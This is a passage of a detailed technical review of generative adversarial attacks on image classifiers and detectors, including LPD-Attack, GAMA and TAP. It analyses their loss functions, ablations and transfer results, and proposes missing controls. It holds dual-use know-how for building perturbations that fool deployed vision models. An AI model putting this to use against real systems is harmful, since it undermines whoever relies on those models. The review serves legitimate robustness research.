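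|---|---|---|
| GAP | 89.1% | 60.7% |
| CDA | 79.9% | 52.9% |
| TAP | 91.0% | 68.7% |

All three attacks lost more than 20 points even though the training pictures stayed the same. An X-ray network is an extreme case, because a VOC classifier has far more in common with an ImageNet one. The X-ray network also has far fewer classes than the ImageNet model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their subject. It does show that replacing an ImageNet surrogate can severely weaken an attack even when the number of objects in the pictures doesn't change.

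ImageNet-trained generators have an advantage against ImageNet classifiers because the generator, surrogate and victim were all trained on the same images. Classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types allow a fairer comparison because they were trained on neither ImageNet nor VOC. The GAMA experiments used the same nine classifiers of this kind as Zhang and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy after attack, with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate.

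| Victims | BIA trained on ImageNet | BIA trained on VOC | GAMA trained on VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ImageNet classifiers | 7.6 | 36.7 | 26.1 |
| 9 bird, car and aircraft classifiers | 29.2 | 63.3 | 59.0 |

The gap between the two BIA generators grows from 29 points to 34 in the second row, though it should shrink if matching data were the whole explanation. ImageNet is still closer to these victims than VOC is, because it contains many kinds of bird and vehicle, but the advantage of ImageNet training evidently goes beyond sharing a dataset with the victim.

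In the same table, BIA, a single-object attack trained on ImageNet, did much more damage to both groups of victims than GAMA did after training on VOC. GAMA did better after training on MS-COCO, but it still left the ImageNet classifiers at 12.0% accuracy, compared with 7.6% for BIA. The figures come from two teams with separate code, so small differences mean little. Even so, someone testing a single-label model should try an ImageNet-trained generator before training one on scenes.

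### The missing controls

Two experiments would separate the effect of the number of objects from other factors. One would test generators trained on ImageNet alongside generators trained on scenes, with multi-label scene classifiers as the targets. The GAMA and LPD-Attack papers compare only scene-trained generators, so their results can't show whether training on scenes helps an attacker.

Nakka and Salzmann ran the closest existing test, on detectors for VOC scenes. Generators trained on ImageNet pictures lowered the detectors' mean average precision from 62.7 to 9.3 with TAP, 14.4 with CDA and 14.5 with GAP, averaged over five ImageNet surrogates. Generators trained on comics lowered it to 10.0 with TAP, 21.1 with CDA and 22.2 with GAP. The test did not cover multi-label classifiers or include a generator trained on scenes for comparison.

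The other experiment is to train the attacks on two equal-sized sets of pictures that differ only in the number of objects per picture. A researcher could take 10,000 MS-COCO pictures with one labelled class and 10,000 with three or more, chosen so that each class appears about equally often in both sets. The surrogate, the number of updates and the victim models would stay the same. If the older attacks came out weaker after training on the crowded pictures and GAMA didn't, that would be good evidence for the Riverside explanation. A useful variant would be to crop single objects out of the crowded pictures, so that both sets come from the same photographs.

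A partial version exists in research on targeted attacks, which try to make the victim model output a chosen class. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes training a generator on ImageNet, MS-COCO or comics and attacking classifiers trained on ImageNet. The generator's training images vary while the victims' training data stays the same. MS-COCO and comics differ in much more than the number of objects, so even this design wouldn't isolate the effect of that number.

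### Failing, or transferring less well

GAP can fairly be said to fail in some settings. The VOC generator trained against ResNet-152 hardly disturbed its own surrogate. In the LPD-Attack paper, the same combination lowered the average accuracy of the six ImageNet classifiers only from 73.8% to 73.1%. The GAMA paper reports 50.1% for that combination, so it is hard to say how badly GAP does.

TAP and BIA usually still transfer when trained on scenes, but less well than GAMA. Trained on VOC, they removed about 40% to 52% of the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy, while GAMA removed 65% to 73%. An attack that halves a model's accuracy is a serious problem for whoever runs the model.

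With MS-COCO and a VGG-19 surrogate, even "less well" is wrong for TAP. It was stronger than GAMA on all four groups of victims.

| Victims | Clean | TAP | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | 73.8 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| MS-COCO classifiers | 66.6 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| VOC classifiers | 82.7 | 33.9 | 36.2 |
| MS-COCO detectors | 59.4 | 11.3 | 18.7 |

Aich and colleagues nevertheless write that GAMA beat its closest rival "in all cases" on the ImageNet classifiers. TAP's lead on those classifiers is small enough to be chance. In GAMA's five repeat runs on VOC, the average over six VOC classifiers ranged from 31.1 to 33.9, a spread about as wide as the 2.7-point gap between the two attacks. TAP's lead on detectors is larger. Although TAP's loss was designed for single-object pictures, with enough varied scenes and a suitable surrogate it was competitive with a method designed for several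 objects.

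## Training a generator on differences between image patches

LPD-Attack (Local Patch Difference) keeps TAP's comparison of clean and perturbed features and adds a second one that compares features at one location in the image at a time. Aich and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference WACV in 2023. They reason that an attack should disturb every part of an object to hide it, and that scenes with several objects help because their parts differ so much. For example, the attack can push the features of a rider's head towards those of the bicycle's tyre.

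### How the attack compares patches

A middle layer of a network produces a grid of features. For a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the third stage of a ResNet-152 produces a 14-by-14 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. In LPD-Attack, a patch is the list of numbers at one position, not a piece of the picture. Each list depends on an area of the picture much larger than the 16-by-16-pixel square at its position, so neighbouring patches contain some of the same information.

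Training follows the same loop as for the older generators, with a multi-label classifier as the surrogate. The new part is the patch comparison, which the software carries out in four steps:

1. It keeps the features of the clean and perturbed pictures from several middle layers.
2. In each layer, it picks a position and takes the perturbed picture's patch there. This is the query patch.
3. From the clean picture, it takes the patch at the same position and 128 patches from other positions.
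4. It measures how similar the query is to each of these clean patches and computes the patch loss from the results.

None of this requires labels, boxes or masks.

The patch comparison comes from Park, Efros and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, who used it for tasks such as turning horses into zebras. They wanted each part of the new picture to match the same part of the old one, so that a zebra's leg appears where the horse's leg was. LPD-Attack has the opposite goal, and its names for the clean patches are also reversed:

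| Clean patch | Usual name | Name in LPD-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| same place as the query | positive | negative |
| other places | negative | positive |

A programmer who put the usual "positives" and "negatives" into the LPD-Attack formula would train the generator to preserve the picture's features.

### The two losses

The global loss averages the mean squared difference between clean and perturbed features over n layers:

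L_global = (1/n) Σ MSE(f_ℓ(x), f_ℓ(x′)).

With a single layer, this is TAP's loss apart from a constant factor. The patch loss is

L_patch = −(1/n) Σ log [ exp(s₀/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + Σᵣ exp(sᵣ/τ)) ],

where s₀ is the query's similarity to the clean patch at the same place, and each sᵣ is its similarity to a patch from another place. The fraction is a softmax share, as if a classifier had to pick out the query's original position from 129 candidates. The temperature τ is 0.07, a value taken from Park and colleagues, and such a low value magnifies small differences in similarity.

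The similarity is the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding numbers. Park and colleagues first scale each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, which makes the similarity a cosine. The LPD-Attack paper doesn't mention this step, but without it a perturbation could alter the loss just by making the features larger.

An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong labels, maximises L_global + L_patch. The update step in the paper's pseudo-code subtracts the gradient, which lowers the sum instead. Code that followed it exactly would train the generator to change the features as little as possible.

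### A worked example

Suppose the software compares a query patch on the rider's head with the clean patch at the same place and with three patches from elsewhere. The table shows how the patch loss depends on these similarities. In each case, the three other patches are equally similar to the query.

| Similarity to the same place | Similarity to the other three | Patch loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0006 |
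| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

In the first row, the perturbation has hardly changed the patch. In the second, the query resembles the patches from other places more than the one from its own, and the loss is over four thousand times as high. The third row shows that the generator can raise the loss further by making the head look more like the rest of the scene. With 128 other patches at a similarity of 0.3, lowering the same-place similarity from 0.9 to 0.2 would raise the loss from 0.024 to 6.3.

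The last row could come from a clear sky, where all four clean patches are almost identical. The generator can hardly raise the loss there, because moving the query away from one patch moves it away from all of them, so the method needs patches that differ.

The example also bears on the claim that older losses allow a generator to damage one object and neglect the rest. Suppose the similarities to the three other patches stay at 0.3, and an attack lowers the same-place similarity to 0 on the person but leaves it at 0.9 on the bicycle. The two patch losses add up to 5.4. Lowering both same-place similarities to 0.2 gives 5.2, so the formula treats concentrated and spread-out damage almost equally. In many layers the features can't be negative, so the similarity can't fall below 0, which limits how much moving one patch away from its original features can raise the loss. TAP's squared distance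 has no such limit and can favour concentrated damage much more strongly.

However, the patch loss does little to make the generator start changing an untouched patch. With three other patches at a similarity of 0.3, lowering the same-place similarity by 0.01 adds 0.00009 to the loss at 0.9 but 0.13 at 0.2. With 128 other patches, the same drop still adds about 40 times as much at 0.2 as at 0.9. For lists of equal length, each 0.01 drop in similarity adds the same amount to the squared distance in the global loss, which may be why the two losses work better together.

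### Small gains on scenes, large gains on ImageNet

Aich and colleagues trained generators on VOC and MS-COCO with the same three surrogate architectures as in the GAMA experiments. They made 20 passes through the data, which took one hour for VOC and ten for MS-COCO on two graphics cards. The table gives average scores after each attack at a budget of 10, using the overlap score for multi-label victims and top-1 accuracy for the others. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

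| Training set | Victims | Clean | GAP | CDA | TAP | LPD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | the surrogates themselves | 83.34 | 55.22 | 54.79 | 53.73 | 52.69 |
| VOC | other VOC classifiers | 83.34 | 56.24 | 55.86 | 55.32 | 54.37 |
| VOC | MS-COCO classifiers | 67.35 | 40.86 | 40.51 | 39.79 | 38.69 |
| VOC | small-picture classifiers | 85.43 | 83.96 | 82.72 | 83.13 | 70.72 |
| VOC | bird, car and aircraft classifiers | 91.03 | 90.50 | 90.21 | 88.61 | 73.72 |
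| VOC | ImageNet classifiers | 73.83 | 73.05 | 72.33 | 69.91 | 45.12 |
| MS-COCO | the surrogates themselves | 67.35 | 41.09 | 39.96 | 34.31 | 34.91 |
| MS-COCO | other MS-COCO classifiers | 67.35 | 41.05 | 41.17 | 37.08 | 36.97 |
| MS-COCO | VOC classifiers | 83.34 | 56.03 | 55.63 | 51.84 | 52.06 |
| MS-COCO | small-picture classifiers | 85.43 | 84.07 | 81.52 | 70.40 | 65.53 |
| MS-COCO | bird, car and aircraft classifiers | 91.03 | 90.64 | 89.98 | 74.88 | 63.39 |
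| MS-COCO | ImageNet classifiers | 73.83 | 73.25 | 71.94 | 42.37 | 27.51 |

On multi-label classifiers, which it was designed to attack, LPD-Attack is at most about one point ahead of TAP. After training on MS-COCO, TAP is slightly ahead in two of the three multi-label comparisons. LPD-Attack's large gains are all on single-label classifiers. After training on VOC, it lowers the accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers to 45.12%, while the older attacks leave it between 69.91% and 73.05%.

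The separate results behind the multi-label averages are even closer. Aich and colleagues report 36 pairings of a surrogate with a multi-label victim, counting both training sets. LPD-Attack did better than TAP in 19 and TAP did better in 17. The winner depended mostly on the surrogate:

| Surrogate | Trained on VOC | Trained on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | LPD-Attack better in 6 of 6 | TAP better in 6 of 6 |
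| VGG-19 | TAP better in 5 of 6 | TAP better in 6 of 6 |
| DenseNet-169 | LPD-Attack better in 6 of 6 | LPD-Attack better in 6 of 6 |

This pattern matters for the ImageNet results. According to the captions, every average covers three surrogates, but the averages for single-label victims exactly match the results for one surrogate, ResNet-152 for VOC and DenseNet-169 for MS-COCO. LPD-Attack won all six multi-label pairings with each of these surrogates. The same two surrogates were the worst for TAP on ImageNet victims in the GAMA experiments, where TAP was strongest with MS-COCO and VGG-19. The two papers' baseline scores differ too much for a direct comparison, but LPD-Attack's lead on ImageNet might be considerably smaller with other surrogates.

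LPD-Attack's gain over TAP on bird, car and aircraft classifiers is also uneven. After training on MS-COCO, LPD-Attack lowered the average accuracy of the three ResNet-50 classifiers to 49.2%, compared with 72.5% for TAP. On the three SENet-154 classifiers, average accuracy was 77.6% with LPD-Attack and 77.2% with TAP, so LPD-Attack had no advantage.

### A suspicious floor under the multi-label scores

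GAP's results suggest that something other than the generators caused part of the damage to multi-label victims. Aich and colleagues trained six GAP generators, one for each combination of surrogate and training set. All six lowered the VOC ResNet-152 classifier's score from 83.1 to between 58.4 and 59.1, and training against that classifier gave no advantage. Yet the same method lowered the average accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers by less than one point.

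The image processing is one possible cause. The supplement to the LPD-Attack paper describes normalising pictures by their mean and standard deviation before they enter the generator, and clamping every attack's output to between 0 and 1 to improve transfer. If the software clamps the normalised values, all colour values below the average become identical, which changes the picture far more than a budget of 10 allows. Scores for unattacked pictures after the same processing would show whether this happened. If it did, the multi-label results would be of little use for comparing the four attacks.

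### The ablations and the targeted test

An ablation removes or varies one part of a method to measure its contribution. Aich and colleagues report three.

In the ablation of the losses, generators were trained on VOC against ResNet-152 and tested on VOC and MS-COCO classifiers. Using both losses worked best, but the full method beat TAP by only 1.2 points on the VOC surrogate itself and 2.0 points on the MS-COCO classifiers. The ablation doesn't cover ImageNet victim models, where the gain was 25 points.

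With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the attack worked best with 256 other patches, but Aich and colleagues chose 128 to save training time. For a 224 by 224 input, the four main stages of DenseNet-169 produce grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions per side. Only the first two grids have 256 positions besides the query, and the last has 49 in total, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to decide whether to repeat patches or use fewer in the deeper layers.

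Using four layers worked best, but this test again used only DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, so it doesn't show that four is a good choice in general. Aich and colleagues conclude that, unlike with TAP, an attacker doesn't need to search for the best single layer. This could save several training runs, but the attacker still has to decide how many layers to use and which ones.

In the targeted test, where the goal was to make the victim model label every picture "person", LPD-Attack beat GAP and CDA by less than half a point, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

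The loss for the targeted version may be part of the problem. Aich and colleagues replace the global loss with binary cross-entropy towards the target label and minimise the sum of this and the patch loss. Minimising the patch loss makes each perturbed patch resemble the clean patch at the same place, so as written, this term works against the attack. Subtracting the patch loss instead would be worth testing. Targeted attacks may also transfer better if they attack intermediate features rather than final scores, as they consistently did in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

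### Objects, local comparison or several layers

The central idea of LPD-Attack is that several objects in one scene provide useful differences between patches. However, the patch loss needs only patches with different features, and these can come from a single object. Aich and colleagues note that many patches can lie on one object and that one patch can contain parts of several. They say a bicycle's engine and tyre already differ enough (they seem to mean a motorbike), so a photograph of a single bicycle against a wall would also work. Park and colleagues likewise contrasted a horse's legs with its other parts and with the background, without needing a second kind of object.

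LPD-Attack's lead over TAP on the ImageNet classifiers was 25 points with VOC training and 15 points with MS-COCO training, although MS-COCO pictures contain more labelled classes on average. If LPD-Attack's advantage depended on having several objects in a picture, the lead should have been larger with MS-COCO. This is only weak evidence against that dependence because the surrogates also differed.

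The large gains on single-label victims could instead come from using several layers. TAP compares features at one layer. Nakka and Salzmann suggested in 2021 that attacking a combination of layers might work better, but they didn't test this. An unrelated per-image attack, which Wang and colleagues list as TAP, had already compared features at all layers. LPD-Attack introduced both several layers and the patch loss, so its lead over TAP doesn't show which was responsible.

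GAMA suggests that neither a patch loss nor more than one surrogate layer is necessary. It learns from the same scenes without either, and it still reduced the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers to between 12% and 26%. But it also uses features from CLIP, so it doesn't show how well one surrogate layer would work alone.

Two later attacks support the view that comparing features in more detail can help even when images don't show several objects, although neither attack compares patches. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, cite LPD-Attack as an example of feature contrast and apply a similar idea to ImageNet pictures. They split each picture into frequency bands that separate broad areas of colour, medium-sized shapes and fine detail. Their loss pushes clean and perturbed features apart in the middle band and keeps them close together in the other bands. The table gives average accuracy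 after attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10.

| Training loss | ImageNet classifiers | Bird, car and aircraft classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| BIA's loss | 24.9 | 51.1 |
| BIA's loss and the frequency contrast | 20.7 | 45.4 |

The improvement of four to six points is much smaller than LPD-Attack's lead over TAP, but this ablation isolates the contrast better because the surrogate and training images stay the same.

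In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on ImageNet against two vision transformers. DINO mainly captures overall shapes, and MAE captures local texture. On average, the generator fooled twelve other models on 65% of images when trained against DINO alone, 66% against MAE alone and 79% against both. Using both worked best on every victim model, but the gain may come from adding a second surrogate rather than from combining global and local features.

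The loss ablation for LPD-Attack includes a version with only the global loss, which is essentially TAP's loss applied to several layers. The most useful missing test is to run that generator on the ImageNet classifiers. This would take little work and would show how much of the 25-point gain comes from the extra layers and how much from the patch loss. A version with the patch loss at a single layer would complete the comparison.

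Testing whether multiple objects matter requires changing how patches are chosen. A researcher could use the object boxes in VOC or MS-COCO to train two generators, one that compares the query patch only with patches from the same object and another that compares it only with patches from different objects. If the second generator's attacks transferred no better than the first's, the advantage would come from comparing features locally, and LPD-Attack should work just as well on pictures with one object. Training it on ImageNet would test that directly, but the paper reports results only for generators trained on VOC and MS-COCO.

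## Using text about object pairs to guide the generator

GAMA, the Riverside group's other attack, also learns from scenes with several objects, but it uses text instead of comparing patches. For each training picture, the software picks a short text that describes a very different scene, such as "car and bicycle" for a picture of a sofa and a bottle. It then trains the generator to move the surrogate's features towards CLIP's vector for that text. In the GAMA paper, Aich and colleagues argue that such texts encode how objects relate in real scenes. GAMA clearly beat the older attacks after training on VOC, but the published experiments don't show that the meaning of the texts was the reason.

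### Choosing a text for each picture

Before training, the software prepares a table of text vectors:

1. It lists every pair of classes in the dataset, for example person and boat.
2. It drops pairs with a 0 in the co-occurrence matrix.
3. It writes a prompt for each remaining pair, such as "a photo depicts person and boat".
4. CLIP's text encoder turns each prompt into a vector of 512 numbers.

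During training, CLIP's image encoder turns the clean picture into a vector of the same length. The software draws 16 prompts at random from the table and keeps the one with the lowest cosine similarity to the picture.

This choice doesn't use the picture's own labels, although the attacker needs labels for the training set to fill in the co-occurrence matrix. CLIP processes only the clean picture, so an attacker could compute all the picture vectors once and store them.

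The chosen prompt is only roughly the least similar to the picture, because it is selected from 16 drawn at random. On average, about 6% of the prompts in the table are less similar than the chosen one. MS-COCO has up to 3,160 pairs, so the draw has only about a 0.5% chance of including the least similar one. A picture also gets a new prompt on each pass through the data, so the generator may have five different targets for it over five passes.

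Aich and colleagues filter the pairs so that no prompt describes an unrealistic scene. They don't report a run without the filter, so its contribution is unknown.

### The three losses

Let z be the surrogate's mid-layer features for the clean picture and ẑ those for the perturbed one. Let ρ_img be CLIP's vector for the clean picture and ρ_txt its vector for the chosen text. The software scales all four to length 1, and the generator learns to minimise the sum of three losses:

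L_surr = cos(z, ẑ)

L_img = −(1/K) ‖ρ_img − ẑ‖²

L_txt = (1/K) ( ‖ẑ − ρ_txt‖² + max(0, α − ‖ẑ − z‖) )

K is the vector length (512), and α is a margin that Aich and colleagues set to 1. L_surr is BIA's loss, which pushes the perturbed features away from the clean ones. L_img pushes them away from CLIP's vector for the clean picture. L_txt pulls them towards the vector for the chosen text, and its second part also pushes them away from the clean features.

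That second push stops once the distance between z and ẑ reaches the margin. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(z, ẑ), so a distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5:

| Similarity of clean and perturbed features | Distance | Remaining push, max(0, 1 − distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

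L_surr has no margin, so the generator still gains from lowering the similarity below 0.5.

Dividing by K makes both CLIP losses very small. Suppose that during training, the similarity between clean and perturbed features falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the similarity of ẑ to CLIP's picture vector falls from 0.05 to −0.05, and the similarity of ẑ to the text vector rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

| Loss | Before | After | Change |
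|---|---|---|---|
| L_surr | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| L_img | −0.0037 | −0.0041 | −0.0004 |
| L_txt | 0.0049 | 0.0035 | −0.0014 |

The surrogate loss accounts for 99.7% of the improvement, and most of the change in L_txt comes from the margin rather than the text. If the code follows the printed formulas, CLIP should matter mainly where the surrogate loss can improve little further.

GAMA compares surrogate features directly with CLIP vectors, so the attacker has to pick a surrogate layer whose features have the same length, 512. Aich and colleagues present this as an advantage because it replaces TAP's search for the best layer. But several layers can still qualify. VGG-19, for example, has eight convolutional layers with 512 channels.

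A layer produces 512 numbers at every position in its grid, and the paper doesn't explain how GAMA reduces the grid to a single vector. Soor and colleagues, who reuse much of the design, average over all positions. If GAMA does the same, its loss doesn't depend on where in the picture the features changed and doesn't specifically reward damage to every object.

### Results on classifiers

The next table adds multi-label victim models to the ImageNet results given earlier, all at a perturbation budget of 10. Each cell gives the average score after GAMA, with the score after the strongest of the four older attacks in brackets. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

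| Training set | Surrogate | VOC classifiers | MS-COCO classifiers | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | no attack | 82.7 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
| VOC | VGG-19 | 32.7 (49.0) | 16.4 (32.6) | 19.6 (35.8) |
| VOC | ResNet-152 | 37.5 (52.8) | 27.9 (35.6) | 22.4 (36.4) |
| VOC | DenseNet-169 | 49.2 (55.8) | 30.5 (36.1) | 26.1 (36.7) |
| MS-COCO | VGG-19 | 36.2 (33.9) | 18.5 (17.7) | 19.8 (17.1) |
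| MS-COCO | ResNet-152 | 39.3 (41.3) | 27.4 (27.5) | 23.2 (24.5) |
| MS-COCO | DenseNet-169 | 23.3 (48.1) | 14.3 (26.7) | 12.0 (29.5) |

After training on VOC, GAMA led in every column, by 6 to 16 points. After training on MS-COCO, its advantage depended almost entirely on one surrogate, DenseNet-169, with which it led by 12 to 25 points. It led by at most two points with ResNet-152 and lost to TAP with VGG-19. These results suggest that text about object pairs is not the main source of GAMA's strength, because such text should help more on MS-COCO, which has more classes and more objects per picture than VOC.

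GAMA trained on VOC also did more damage to classifiers for small pictures, birds, cars and aircraft than the older attacks did. The paper's text gives this lead as about 13 points, the same figure as for ImageNet, but its table shows average leads of only 5 to 9 points, depending on the surrogate.

The five repeat runs mentioned earlier used VGG-19 as the surrogate and left the six VOC classifiers with an average score of 32.1. *Supplementary material for “GAMA”* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) also gives the scores for each victim. Scores for the two VGG victims varied by less than 0.4 points between runs, while those for the four ResNet and DenseNet victims varied by 3 to 5 points each. GAMA's 16-point lead over BIA with this surrogate is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but its leads of two points or less with ResNet-152 on MS-COCO could easily be chance results.

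Aich and colleagues also trained GAMA against all three surrogates at once. On VOC, the victim models scored 43.6 against the combined generator, compared with 32.7 against the best single-surrogate generator. On MS-COCO, the scores were 23.3 and 14.3. They report no significant advantage from combining surrogates, but the combined generator was even weaker than the average of the three single-surrogate generators on both datasets. They suggest that the surrogates' middle layers don't add useful information to one another.

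### How much CLIP adds

The ablation in the GAMA paper used VOC and a ResNet-152 surrogate, with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as victims. Aich and colleagues first trained a generator with L_img alone, then added L_txt and finally L_surr. Each addition strengthened the attack on both VOC and ImageNet classifiers.

This order leaves out the most useful run, which is the surrogate loss without CLIP. The BIA baseline uses the same loss but may differ in other ways. For example, BIA usually uses the third pooling layer of a VGG network, which has only 256 channels, so GAMA has to use a different layer. Aich and colleagues also changed the activation function in GAMA's generator to stabilise training, and they don't say whether they made the same change to the baselines. These differences may therefore explain part of GAMA's lead over BIA.

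A later ablation in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* comes closer to isolating the effect of the CLIP losses. It compares the paper's method, PDCL-Attack, with GAMA and BIA using the same surrogate loss. All the generators were trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. The table gives average accuracy after attack.

| Training loss | Bird, car and aircraft classifiers | ImageNet classifiers |
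|---|---|---|
| surrogate loss only (BIA) | 51.1 | 42.9 |
| with GAMA's CLIP losses | 48.6 | 40.9 |
| with PDCL's CLIP loss, fixed prompt | 46.7 | 40.4 |
| with PDCL's CLIP loss, learned prompt | 43.9 | 38.6 |

GAMA's CLIP losses added 2.5 points on the first group of victims and 2 on the second. Its lead over BIA was much larger, 11 to 16 points, on ImageNet classifiers after training on VOC. ImageNet's labels don't record pairs of objects, so this experiment tests GAMA's losses rather than its use of pairs. The layer problem may also affect the experiment.

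PDCL-Attack compares CLIP's text vectors with the output of CLIP's image encoder for the perturbed picture, rather than with surrogate features, so both sides of the comparison come from the same trained model. The loss pulls the perturbed picture towards the name of a dissimilar class and away from the name of the true class. A learned prompt replaces words such as "a photo of a" with 16 trainable vectors.

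The push away from the true class may have no effect. Its margin is 1, so it stops once the similarity falls to 0.5, and CLIP's similarity between a photograph and a matching caption is typically already below that, at about 0.3. PDCL-Attack's gain over GAMA may therefore come mostly from using CLIP as a second surrogate. Using CLIP this way slows training, which takes about 33 hours compared with 12 for BIA.

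The supplement to the GAMA paper also compares five versions of CLIP. Names starting with RN refer to ResNets, and names starting with ViT refer to vision transformers. The averages below cover the same six architectures for each dataset, and the generators were trained on VOC.

| CLIP version | Vector length | VOC classifiers | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 1,024 | 49.2 | 33.1 |
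| RN101 | 512 | 48.9 | 32.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 512 | 50.1 | 34.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 768 | 47.9 | 25.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 512 | 32.7 | 19.6 |

Aich and colleagues conclude that the transformers work better because their representations are more effective. But ViT-B/32, which is also a transformer, gave the weakest attack on both groups of victims. It was about one point behind RN50, which is within the variation between repeated runs, so it is fair to say that it did no better than RN50.

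The ViT-L/14 result is hard to interpret. The supplement states that all five runs used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, but the ViT-B/16 scores match the main paper's VGG-19 results almost exactly. With RN50, RN101 and ViT-B/32, the attack also damaged the two VGG victims by far the most, as it usually does when the surrogate is VGG-19. Only the ViT-L/14 scores look like those of a ResNet-152 surrogate, so the table probably mixes two surrogates. VGG-19 also has no convolutional layer with 1,024 channels to match RN50, and the supplement doesn't explain how that run worked.

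If the other four runs used VGG-19, the right comparison is BIA with that surrogate, which scored 49.0 on VOC and 35.8 on ImageNet. In that comparison, GAMA with RN50, RN101 or ViT-B/32 was no better than BIA on VOC (within about a point) and only 2 to 3 points better on ImageNet. That agrees with the gain of about two points in the PDCL ablation. GAMA had a large lead only with ViT-B/16, the version used in all its main experiments. ViT-B/32 was trained on the same kind of data as ViT-B/16 and differs mainly in that it splits images into larger patches. That difference seems too small to explain a gap of 17 points on VOC.

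### Whether the text's meaning matters

The main objection to GAMA is that it compares surrogate features with CLIP vectors, which come from a separately trained network. Both are lists of 512 numbers, but the 17th number in a VGG-19 layer might respond to fur while the 17th number in a CLIP vector doesn't. A high cosine similarity between the two lists therefore doesn't show that they represent similar things.

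If the 512 channels of a surrogate layer are reordered and the next layer's weights are reordered to match, the surrogate gives the same predictions, but its features' similarity to a CLIP vector changes. With two channels, for example, the features (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8 to the vector (1, 0). Swapping the channels gives (0.6, 0.8), and the similarity drops to 0.6. GAMA's CLIP losses therefore depend on the order of the channels, which is arbitrary and unrelated to the objects in the scene.

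The formulas simplify in a way that makes the objection stronger. Because all the vectors have length 1, L_img and the text part of L_txt add up to

(2/K) ẑ · (ρ_img − ρ_txt).

The two losses together therefore just push the surrogate's features in the direction ρ_txt − ρ_img. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy largely separate regions, so this direction is probably fairly similar for every image.

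L_img has a related weakness. It is meant to make the perturbed features differ from CLIP's description of the clean picture, but the surrogate's clean features don't particularly resemble that description to begin with, so there is no meaningful similarity to remove.

CLIP could still help indirectly. Similar pictures have similar CLIP vectors, so street scenes might share one target direction and kitchens another. The generator might then learn a separate pattern for each kind of scene, even if the directions are arbitrary. A fixed direction might also make training more stable.

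Three controls would separate these possibilities:

- **No CLIP:** train with the surrogate loss alone, at GAMA's layer and with GAMA's generator.
- **Shuffled CLIP vectors:** rearrange the 512 numbers of every CLIP vector in the same random order. This preserves all the similarities between pictures and texts but changes which surrogate channel each number is compared with.
- **Random vectors:** replace each text vector and each picture vector with a random one, which removes CLIP's information about the scenes as well.

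If GAMA did equally well with random vectors, the content of the texts would not matter. If it did well with shuffled vectors but not with random ones, CLIP would be useful for sorting scenes. Training on VOC takes about an hour, so five runs of each control would take 15 hours on one graphics card. The GAMA paper and its supplement report none of these controls, and the closest published tests are of attacks with different designs.

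The PDCL-Attack experiments compared several prompt wordings. With "a photo of a" followed by the class name, the attack left the bird, car and aircraft classifiers at 46.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 47.7% with "a sketch style of a" and 47.8% with a prompt in which a new random vector replaced one context word at every training step. The class name stayed in the prompt, so this test shows only that the wording around the name matters little.

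*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* includes a more direct comparison. Its generator, CGNC, takes a CLIP text vector for the class that the victim should output. One ablation replaces this vector with a one-hot label, a row of zeros with a single 1 that only identifies the class. The table gives success rates for eight target classes with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

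| Input to the generator | VGG-16 | GoogleNet | Inception-v3 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot label | 56.6 | 51.1 | 47.4 | 74.7 |
| CLIP text vector | 56.6 | 54.3 | 49.7 | 76.0 |
| CLIP text vector, with extra attention layers | 63.4 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 82.7 |

The text vector raised the success rate by less than two points on average, and by almost nothing on VGG-16. The attention layers, which feed the text vector into further parts of the generator, added about six points. The ablation doesn't test these layers with one-hot labels, so that gain may come from the layers rather than the text. CGNC also passes the text vector through trainable layers, which can learn to convert it into a more useful form. GAMA has no such step, so CGNC's small gain doesn't show that GAMA's comparison works.

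Soor and colleagues tested four prompt wordings, from plain "person and bicycle" to "a photo of a person and bicycle". The VGG-16 victim's score stayed between 5.85 and 6.35. The score for "a photo depicts", 6.11, is identical to GAMA's published result for the same surrogate and victim, so they may have taken it from there. All four prompts name the same two objects, so the test doesn't compare prompts that name the right objects with prompts that name the wrong ones.

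Aich and colleagues also used CLIP to label some perturbed VOC pictures, and the top two labels changed. This shows that the perturbations affect CLIP, but not that they move a picture towards its chosen text. A more informative test would count how often a picture of a sofa and a bottle is labelled as a car or a bicycle when its target text is "car and bicycle". GAMA chooses a new text on each pass, so this test would need a generator trained with one fixed text per picture.

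### Pairs, triples and better sampling

GAMA describes every scene with two classes, even when the scene contains five. With 80 classes, there are 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 possible triples. Aich and colleagues write that a table of triples would be tedious to compute for a large training set.

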